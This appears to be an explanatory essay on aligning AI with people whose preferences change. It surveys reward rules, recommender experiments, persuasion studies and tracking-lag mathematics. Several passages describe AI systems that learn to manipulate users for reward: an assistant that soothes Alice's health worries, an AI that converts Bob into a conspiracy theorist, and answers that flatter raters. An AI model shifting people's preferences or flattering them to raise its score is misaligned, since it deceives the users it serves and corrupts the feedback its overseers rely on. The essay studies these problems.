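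Suppose two friends share twenty dinners. If the assistant books ten Thai restaurants for one friend and then ten Italian ones for the other, the counts are 10 and 0 at the first checkpoint and 10 and 10 at the second, so the product of all four is zero. If it alternates, the counts are 5 and 5, then 10 and 10, and the product is 2,500. A score based only on the final totals would be 100 either way, even though the first schedule makes one friend wait ten dinners.

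Klassen and colleagues also discuss group preferences that change, but this scoring rule doesn't specify how to count them. If a friend who loved steakhouses becomes a vegetarian after the tenth dinner, someone still has to decide whether her steak dinners count as meals she wanted.

### Static and dynamic alignment

"Do what people want" is ambiguous. Under *static alignment*, a system pursues the particular things people wanted when developers trained it. Under *dynamic alignment*, it pursues whatever people currently want. If people come to include animals in their idea of harm, only a dynamic system updates to match.

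The best reason for dynamic alignment is that later generations have as much right to revise their values as the current one. A static system could also interfere with that revision. It achieves its goals more easily if people still want what they wanted when it was trained, so a persuasive one would have an incentive to withhold information that might change their minds. A weaker reason, which supporters sometimes add, is that human values improve over time. It is weaker because a system that follows every change would follow a moral decline as readily as an advance.

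Dynamic alignment has drawbacks of its own. To keep up with what users want, a system may need access to their conversations, browsing and location. It also has an incentive to influence their preferences because, as Klassen and colleagues point out, less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy. Faults are also harder to spot than in a static system, where any change in goals is a fault. When a dynamic system's goals change, someone has to find out whether its users' preferences changed first.

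A fixed goal seems most attractive for something like a warning at a nuclear waste site, where the people most likely to want a change may be malicious. But languages change over thousands of years, so even that warning would stop working if it never changed. The choice is less stark for ordinary assistants, because a developer who replaces a frozen model every six months still follows users' changing preferences, in six-month steps. The worry about later generations applies mainly to systems that nobody can replace.

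Defenders of a fixed target can reply that only *instrumental* preferences change, meaning preferences for things as a means to something else. Someone who switches from long answers to short ones may have valued her time all along. On this view, people have deeper values that they don't want to lose, and developers should identify those values and hold them fixed. Some evidence supports stability. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people kept the same goals while changing how they pursued them, and Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in few of their survey respondents.

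But Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that values differ between generations and that people reorganise what they care about as they age. The reply is consistent with this evidence only if the fixed values are very general. The convert and his earlier self may both have wanted to live well, but an assistant can't work out from that how to handle his Saturdays. People also can't readily say which of their values are basic, so a developer who tries to lock in the basic ones may lock in a passing opinion by mistake. Even if the reply is right, the instrumental preferences still change, and an assistant has to keep measuring them.

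*Value lock-in* occurs when values that would otherwise have changed stay the same, in this case because AI systems reflect them back. A reading assistant that recommends only what matches a user's past ratings may never show her the book that would have changed her taste. Her next ratings then confirm the old ones, a feedback loop that researchers have simulated. An employer who uses AI to score applicants against written criteria can have the same problem, because a manager reading the applications might have noticed an unusual candidate and realised that the criteria were wrong.

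The opposite danger is that a system follows every change in a person's preferences, and so treats a craving, the result of a successful fraud or the effect of its own persuasion as a new instruction. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues compare formal criteria for changes that the AI itself causes, but a developer also needs some account of what makes a change legitimate.

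### What makes a change legitimate

One proposal is that a change counts if it survives reflection. This rules out the late-night whisky order if the woman regrets it in the morning. But a cult member may reflect on his new beliefs for hours a day, using only arguments the cult has given him. And many harmless changes involve no reflection, such as gradually coming to like bitter food.

Better information is another possible test. Kanwal and Tran require that an AI system should not, on average, increase the factual error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. They report from their earlier research that students' preferences about education can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting these theories changes the preferences. They exclude moral disagreement from the rule, so it can't settle most of what is at issue in a religious conversion. It would also allow persuasion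 through carefully selected true statements. A prospective parent may not be able to get the most relevant information until the child arrives.

Developers could instead ask whether the person approved of the change beforehand. The change that Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, wants would pass this test. He values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he plans to spend time with a friend who has the right balance. But the test would have blocked many moral improvements. Plenty of people who supported a ban on interracial marriage in 1972 would have rejected any plan to change their minds.

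Approval afterwards has the reverse weakness. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses an objection from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed her values. More thorough manipulation would then pass the test of later approval more easily. An example in Pettigrew's book shows that this can happen without a manipulator. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty, and waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and prefer it to any other she could have had, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

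Kanwal and Tran's version of this test judges a whole course of events by the preferences a person has at the end. The result depends on when the end is, since a child who hates piano practice at twelve may be grateful for it at thirty. Sometimes no option passes. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the book, so she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

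Requiring a person to approve of a change in their preferences both before and after it happens rules out most manipulation, but it also rules out conversions that the person would have objected to beforehand. Applied strictly, this requirement would lock in the person's existing preferences, even though it was meant to prevent lock-in.

Another possible test is whether the person could have slowed, stopped or reversed the change. The cult fails this test if it punishes people who leave, whatever its members now believe. A developer can check this without deciding whose values are better, which makes it the most practical of the tests for an AI system. But nobody can turn back halfway through becoming a parent, and some people enter a strict treatment programme precisely because they can't easily leave. It is also unclear whether a recommendation feed passes if users can close it at any time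 but find it hard to do so.

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* combines several of these ideas. It treats a person's preferences and beliefs as part of what a system affects, along with the outside world. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over time under five constraints. It should pass the tests of later approval and factual accuracy, avoid creating conflict between layers of preference, limit how far it shifts the person's preferences, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran present these constraints as one possible set and haven't yet tested them on a working system.

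The limit on influence shows how much work remains. It compares a person's expected preferences with the system, at each date, with those under a baseline such as minimal intervention or a human tutor:

gap at time t = distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline)

The gap must stay below a ceiling at every date, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a budget. Suppose a reading assistant raises someone's taste for long articles from 0.5 to 0.6 in its first week, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stays there. The gap is 0.1 every week, so the sum reaches 5.2 after a year. Any lasting change, even a welcome one, will eventually exceed a fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the ceiling to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap, so the assistant could produce the whole 0.1 overnight. Limiting how much the gap can grow from one week to the next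 would limit the speed.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a good baseline for limiting manipulation but a poor one when existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. If the woman who has stopped drinking would have started again without her assistant, an assistant that helps her stay sober moves her further from the baseline than one that orders the whisky.

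## Preferences that the AI itself changes

An AI system that serves its user's latest preferences can raise its score by getting better at giving her what she wants, or by changing what she wants into something easier to provide. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developer trained it to maximise future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up ordering fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. If the developer then measures her preferences again, the assistant will appear to be doing well.

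Alice's preferences are *influenceable*, meaning that the AI system's behaviour can change them. Each measurement may record a preference that the system has already altered, so measuring more often doesn't solve the problem.

### A decision problem in which preferences can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the AI observes the state of the world and takes an action. The action earns a reward and affects which state comes next, and the AI's goal is to collect as much total reward as possible. One fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

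- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state θ would give to that step

The symbol θ covers anything about the person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. A person in one state can also score a step that happens while they are in a different one. For example, a sober person can say how an assistant should treat her when she is drunk.

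In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his ordinary self at the next step. The two versions of Bob score the actions differently:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the reward for each step is the one Bob would give at the time. Leaving him alone earns 10 a step, or 10H over H steps. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step loses 100 on the first step, while he still objects, and then earns 100 a step, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, the AI earns more by leaving him alone (20 versus 0). It earns more by converting him over three steps (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100).

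Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if he does become one, he will want the AI always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the developer must still choose which set of Bob's preferences to use in scoring each step. The most obvious choice, the preferences he has at that step, leads the AI to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

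A critic could object that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score it at −1,000. Conversion would then need 13 steps instead of three to produce a higher total score. Bob could set a larger penalty for longer periods, but converted Bob could raise his own figure too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, as does Pettigrew's weighted average of selves.

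### How ordinary training rewards influence

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use a scoring rule close to the one that converts Bob. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and users click according to their preferences at the time. The training algorithm treats the way users' tastes respond to recommendations as part of the environment, so it will favour any actions that lead to more clicks later, including ones that change those tastes, even if nobody intends the influence.

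A different weakness of chatbot training is that raters judge an answer after reading it, so the answer may already have affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring everything by the person's final preferences. Under that rule, the AI converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because converted Bob awards 100 for the step and unconverted Bob would award 10. An answer can similarly earn a higher rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering.

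A developer might instead freeze the reward model at the start, so that later changes in the person can't raise the score. If the developer measured Bob's preferences before he saw any conspiracy theories, the AI doesn't steer him towards them. But if the developer measured them afterwards, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and would draw him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a version of value lock-in that affects one person. Retraining may not end it, because each time the developer asks Bob what he wants, he wants more conspiracy theories.

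Serving someone's initial preferences can make them hate the result. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, where he loses the ambition and scores each step at −10. The frozen reward model still counts each of those steps as a success.

### Longer and shorter planning horizons

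A system's *planning horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count when its actions are compared during training. Developers choose this number, so a short horizon seems like a simple safeguard.

A short horizon does rule out slow influence. If it takes 30 steps to change someone's taste, a system trained over ten steps never completes the change in training, so it can't learn that the change would increase its reward. A short horizon can also leave too little time for the gains from influence to exceed the losses. Suppose a reader gives a varied news feed 6 points a day, but would give a narrow one 7 if her interests shrank to fit it, and she would lose 60 points of satisfaction while they shrank. The narrow feed would gain only 30 points over 30 days, which is less than the 60 lost, but it would gain 365 over a year.

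Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems in which a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best they could get without it, a system with a long enough planning horizon will cause the change when it maximises total reward, scored at each moment by the preferences the person has then.

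However, a short planning horizon can leave out later harm. Suppose a reader who trusts a feed gives an honest headline 5 points and an exaggerated one 8, but after one exaggeration she stops trusting the feed and gives every headline 1. A system that looks one step ahead picks the exaggerated headline. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with the honest one, because honest then exaggerated earns 5 + 8 = 13 points, while starting with the exaggerated one earns only 8 + 1 = 9. If it replans at every step, it keeps choosing honest headlines. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

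In an appendix they construct a case in which influence is impossible over one step and increases total reward over a medium horizon, but not over two steps or a long horizon. A developer therefore can't choose a safe horizon without some idea of how quickly each kind of influence works and when its drawbacks appear.

### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each is a rule for scoring a whole course of events.

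| Rule | Preferences that score each step | What the AI does to Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converts him even over one step | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he starts that way | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
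| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for better preferences that the AI helps someone reach, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, provided the AI doesn't alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he starts that way | Chooses clickbait, and can't do tasks that need planning |
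| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone must pick the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in ParetoUD) if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Under ParetoUD, the AI picks one of these policies that it can't improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another.

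This rule can be stricter than it sounds. Suppose the AI could show Bob a reliable fact-check. Ordinary Bob scores it at 15 and prefers it to being left alone. Converted Bob scores it at −200 and prefers being left alone, which he scores at −100. The rule forbids the fact-check because converted Bob objects, even though he will never exist unless the AI converts him.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either lead to unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their results on five toy problems support this. Six of the rules recommend something the researchers judge clearly undesirable in at least one problem. The other two never do, but the AI takes the default action in all five problems under constrained real-time reward and in four under ParetoUD.

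The remaining problem is that ParetoUD permits some questionable influence. In one example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because no version of Charlie rates it below doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues classify the result as hard to assess.

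Another example suggests that a ninth rule of the same kind would also fail. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will want the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case has the same actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would be less sure about Diana, yet a rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike.

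Adding the missing facts, such as whether the content is true or whether the person signed up for a trainer, could separate these two cases. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact for a system as open-ended as a social media feed. Most of the missing facts are also the ones that the tests of legitimate change depend on, so the developer still has to choose among those tests.

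The paper's counterexamples show that each of these rules fails in some cases, but not how often. An assistant that converts file formats has little chance to change anyone's values, so any of the eight rules would probably work for it. The choice matters for companions, tutors, therapy chatbots and news feeds, where influence is likely or even the product's purpose.

### Simulated users of a recommender system

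Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already tried two of these ideas on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each user's taste as an angle on a circle and started everyone near 130°. Users chose items according to their current taste, which then moved towards whatever seemed likely to be more convenient, given what the system was showing. Users near 80° or 270° chose more predictably, which let a system get more engagement from them.

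The researchers compared a myopic system with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long horizon. Both shifted users' tastes, and the long-horizon system pushed them strongly towards a single taste. The researchers then trained new versions of both systems to score well by users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed if the system had shown items at random.

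| Total score according to | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, new objective | Long-horizon, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at users' current tastes would have chosen the original long-horizon system, which beat the myopic one by 31%. The same system did slightly more harm than good when judged by users' initial tastes. The new objective reduced its engagement by 30% but gave it the best score on both of the other standards.

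These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the new versions on the same three scores they used to judge them. They also designed the simulation to reward shifting users' tastes. The experiment shows that the problem can arise and that a changed objective can reduce it, but it can't show how common the problem is on real platforms.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict from past choices how tastes would change under a new system. For a long-horizon system with the original objective, the model predicted a combined score of 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For the new objective, it predicted 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the one that shifted tastes more.

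### Experiments on real people

Whether an AI can change real people's views is a separate question from whether its training rewards it for doing so. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied the first question by asking 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These participants could accept the suggestions one word at a time or ignore them.

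Both the posts and the participants' answers to a later survey shifted towards the model's side. This shows that an assistant can influence people without arguing with them, by making some opinions easier to write down. The survey was part of the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed the effect for two months. The effect doesn't seem to depend on people treating the AI as an authority. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it also occurs when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*,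 report that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. But people's view of the source still matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased.

The largest of these experiments compares AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. For most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

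AI moved people by about 14 points compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3 points. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved people by 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It averaged 294 words a message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. Training a system on listeners' reactions alone would therefore do little to favour true claims over false ones.

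In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, and 2,782 rated the policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

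The AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade, and it had the attention of paid participants. The results therefore show what a system could do if its training rewarded persuasion, but not how much an ordinary assistant changes its users. However, each effect comes from a single conversation on a topic, while many people talk to an assistant every day. If 1.9 points remained from each of ten conversations and the effects added up, the total would be 19 points. Nobody has tested whether they add up this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

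### Opinions, donations and preferences

None of these results shows a lasting change in what people want. Suppose someone supports a new railway after an AI tells her it would halve her journey to work. If she wanted a short commute all along, the AI has changed only her opinion of how to get one. A donation is also weak evidence, since a person can give 40 pence after a moving conversation without caring any more about the charity a month later. The follow-up suggests that something like this happened.

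The small effect on attitudes that lasted for months comes closest to preference drift, but it could reflect changed beliefs about what the policies would do. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people both what they hope a policy will achieve and whether they support it, and repeat both questions over several months.

The distinction matters less for training. A reward model learns from whatever the person says or clicks, and that data doesn't separate a changed value from a changed belief or a passing mood. Carroll and colleagues accept that current methods mix these together, which is why their θ covers all of them. Alice's assistant would gain just as much by falsely persuading her that fast food is harmless as by making her care less about her health. The remedies differ, because correcting the false belief might restore her old choices, but if she no longer cares about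 her health, there may be no false belief to correct.

### Influence compared with what

One objection to treating influence itself as a fault is that all advice influences people. Teachers change what their pupils enjoy, doctors change what their patients worry about, and friends pass on their tastes in music. A tutor or therapist who had no influence would be useless. Forbidding all influence would rule out any assistant that people use.

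Zero influence is the wrong target, as the objection says. But unlike a friend's advice, an AI assistant's advice comes from a process that tried out millions of replies and kept those that people rated highest. The same assistant may also advise millions of people, while a friend talks to only a few. Those differences are reasons to look at how an AI changes people, although they don't show which changes are bad. To measure the change, a developer needs a baseline, as with Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence.

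Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. This definition is useful because it includes accidental side effects, so a developer can apply it without guessing at a system's aims. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. Inaction also works poorly as a baseline in cases of addiction, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge.

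The person's initial preferences are easier to measure, but using them as the baseline counts every new interest as damage. The random recommender in the 2022 simulation avoids this by letting tastes develop. But it can still influence those tastes, because a random selection reflects the catalogue. If 90% of the available videos are about football, users' "natural" tastes may lean towards football.

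A randomised comparison group is more practical. A company could give some users a plain version of its assistant, with no memory and no training on their reactions, and ask both groups the same questions over time. Suppose the share of people who prefer news that matches their own politics rises from 40% to 50% among ordinary users and from 40% to 47% in the comparison group. Memory and training on reactions would then account for about three of the ten points. If the company re-measured only its ordinary users, it would see a ten-point change and might train the assistant to follow all of it.

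The plain version also influences people, so the comparison measures only the effect of adapting to users, not the effect of having an assistant. The groups may also affect each other, because people share what they read. Someone still has to judge whether the three points are a harm, since a tutor that gave its pupils a taste for mathematics would show up the same way.

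## How far a learner falls behind a moving target

A developer that decides to follow people's changing preferences has to estimate them from noisy judgements, most of which are out of date. Averaging more judgements reduces the noise but also brings in older ones. The result is a *tracking lag*, the distance between the moving target and the learner's current estimate.

### Why more data can make an estimate worse

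Suppose a company wants to estimate, on a numerical scale, how much detail users like in an answer. Each judgement is the true value at that moment plus an independent random error with variance s². The true value rises by a constant amount v between judgements, and the company estimates it by averaging the last n judgements.

The average has two sources of error. The random errors partly cancel, which leaves a variance of s²/n. The judgements are also about n/2 steps old on average, so the average trails the true value by about vn/2. Adding the variance to the square of this lag gives:

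squared error ≈ s²/n + v²n²/4

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to n, −s²/n² + v²n/2, equals zero:

best n = (2s²/v²)^(1/3)

If s is 1 and v is 0.01, the best n is about 27. The typical error below is the square root of the total squared error.

| Judgements averaged | Squared error from noise | Squared error from drift | Typical error |
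|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

An average of 200 judgements is no more accurate than the latest judgement alone. The usual formula gives the average a standard error of 0.07, but it is actually off by about 1.

This damage comes only from old data. If the company collects judgements eight times as fast, the target moves an eighth as far between them. The best window then holds about 109 judgements but covers half as much time as before, and the typical error halves. With a fixed target, eight times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.8, so drift reduces the benefit of extra data even when that data is fresh.

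A drift of 0.01 per judgement is fast. Suppose instead that the target moves by one unit a year. A company that collects 100 judgements a day should average about the last two weeks, and its typical error will be 0.03. A personal assistant that gets one judgement a day from one user should average about the last two months, and its typical error will be 0.15. Tracking one person is therefore harder than tracking a population that moves at the same speed. In both cases, the developer can estimate s by repeating questions within a session and v by repeating them months later.

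The same split appears in more general settings. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) bounds the error of an estimate from the latest r samples by the sum of a statistical error and a drift error. Most training algorithms don't average past data, however. They adjust the model by a small step after each new batch. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, show that the squared distance from the target eventually falls to at most a constant multiple of:

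ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

Here η is the step size, σ² is the variance of the noise, Δ is how far the best answer typically moves between steps, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from the best answer. Increasing η makes the learner respond more to noise, while decreasing it makes the learner lag further behind the best answer, so no choice of η makes the sum arbitrarily small. When drift is small relative to noise, the best step size is (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3).

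Algorithms for fixed targets often shrink their steps towards zero, so they would eventually stop following a moving target. Cutler and colleagues recommend starting with large steps, which close the initial distance quickly, and then reducing them to this best size but no further.

### Windows, discounting and restarts

An average of the last n judgements uses a *sliding window*, which gives full weight to recent data and none to anything older. *Discounting* instead reduces the weight of old judgements gradually:

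new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × latest judgement

With discounting, a judgement that is k steps old has weight λ(1 − λ)^k. For small λ, the squared error under steady drift is about s²λ/2 + v²/λ², which is the window formula with λ = 2/n. In the example, the best λ is about 7.4% and the typical error is again 0.24, so discounting and a window work about equally well under steady drift. Developers can discount old comparisons in a similar way when they train a language model.

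A third method is to discard all earlier judgements at regular intervals and start again. In the same example, the best interval is about 60 judgements, and the typical error over the whole cycle is 0.33. Most of the extra error comes just after each restart, when the learner has only one or two judgements. For this reason, Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, call erasing the whole history inefficient. However, they prove that worst-case losses grow at the same rate with periodic resetting as with a sliding window.

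The methods differ more after a sudden change. Suppose the target jumps by two units and then stays still. Ten judgements later, the window of 27 is still off by 1.26 on average, while the discounted estimate is off by 0.93 because it gives the newest judgements more weight. After 27 judgements, the window contains no data from before the jump, but the discounted estimate is still off by 0.25. With restarts, the error depends on when the jump comes. If it comes halfway between two restarts, the average is still one unit off just before the next restart.

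An assistant that picks which style of answer to show has another problem, because it gets feedback only on the style it picked. Researchers study this as a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the chosen option's reward. When nothing changes, the best algorithms have a total loss that grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of choices. Garivier and Moulines prove in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) that any algorithm this efficient in a fixed world can lose almost in proportion to T, on the order of T/log T, when rewards change abruptly. Such an algorithm almost never retries an option it has rejected, so it can take very long to discover that the option has improved.

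### What regret bounds promise

*Regret* is the total extra cost of a learner's decisions compared with the best decision at each date:

regret = Σ [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*_t)]

Here f_t(x) is the cost of decision x at date t, x_t is the learner's decision and x*_t is the best one. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, study how small a learner can keep its expected regret if costs change by no more than a *variation budget* V:

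Σ max over x of |f_t(x) − f_(t−1)(x)| ≤ V

Comparing a learner with the best decision at each date is a demanding test. In one published example, the cost is x² in the first half of the period and x² − 2x in the second. The best decision is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed decision is 1/2, which is wrong in both halves and costs T/4 more over T dates than switching from 0 to 1. Training a reward model on pooled comparisons from two periods with opposite preferences causes the same problem.

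The budget allows both gradual drift and sudden shocks. A companion paper, *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), illustrates this with two patterns of change that use the same budget, one over the whole period and the other within its first third.

Besbes and colleagues prove that when costs are convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the learner gets noisy information about which direction reduces them, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). It would be of order √T if nothing changed. Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions (T) with a budget of 1 (V) lead to a regret of 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, compared with 0.001 in a fixed world. A budget of 1,000 raises the regret to 0.1 per decision.

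A simple algorithm achieves this rate by restarting every (T/V)^(2/3) decisions, which is every 10,000 for the smaller budget and every 100 for the larger one. The best length for a sliding window also depends on the two-thirds power of the drift speed.

If V grows more slowly than T, meaning that change becomes rarer or smaller relative to the number of decisions, the average regret per decision can fall to zero. Under steady drift, V grows in proportion to T, and Besbes and colleagues prove that regret must then grow in proportion to T as well. The average regret per decision therefore never disappears, just as no step size removed the tracking error.

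The bounds also assume that the learner gets feedback on the current costs after every decision, with independent noise, and that it knows V in advance. Underestimating V can make the regret bound much larger. In an example from Besbes and colleagues, a learner tunes its restarts for a constant V when V is really T^(1/4). For a million decisions, that means planning for a V of 1 when it is about 32. The guaranteed regret is then of order T^(11/12) instead of T^(3/4), or ten times as large, ignoring constant factors.

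Later algorithms don't need to know the speed of change. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) chooses a window from the data, and its error guarantee is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* starts with the latest sample and tries longer windows for as long as they pass a test on the data. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) reports simulations with an unknown variation budget, in which an algorithm that adjusted its window as it ran had much lower regret than one with a preset window. These results make it easier to choose a window, but even the best window leaves a lag.

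None of these bounds measures the learner's influence on the target. Regret scores each decision by the losses at that date, even if the learner's earlier decisions helped to produce them. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, an AI that shows him conspiracy theories has no regret. Cutler and colleagues extend their results to data that reacts to the learner, but their algorithm then tracks an *equilibrium*, a decision that is best for the data it produces. Their assumptions guarantee exactly one equilibrium at each date, so they don't hold in Bob's case, which has one equilibrium where he is a conspiracy theorist and another where he isn't.

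### An assistant that holds its user back

Tomašev and colleagues model a case in which the learner also affects the person it is tracking. Every user has a personal AI assistant, and values are points in a space with 60 dimensions. The model follows three quantities:

- E, the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in current society
- V, the values the user holds
- M, the assistant's estimate of the user's values

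At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, so it is an average of the user's past values that gives more weight to recent ones. The user learns from experience, which moves V a fraction w of the way towards E. But the assistant reflects her past values back to her, which moves V a fraction α of the way towards M. The full model adds the influence of other users and small random changes in each user's values.

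To derive the lags, leave out those additions and suppose the environment moves in one direction at a constant speed v. After a while, all three quantities move at speed v with constant gaps between them. The assistant moves at speed λ(V − M), so V − M = v/λ. The user moves at speed w(E − V) − α(V − M), which must also equal v. Substituting the first result gives:

user's lag = E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

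assistant's lag = E − M = user's lag + v/λ

The default settings are v = 0.002, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Without the assistant's influence, the user trails the environment by 0.002/0.05, or 0.04. With that influence, the user trails the environment by 0.08 and the assistant trails it by 0.10.

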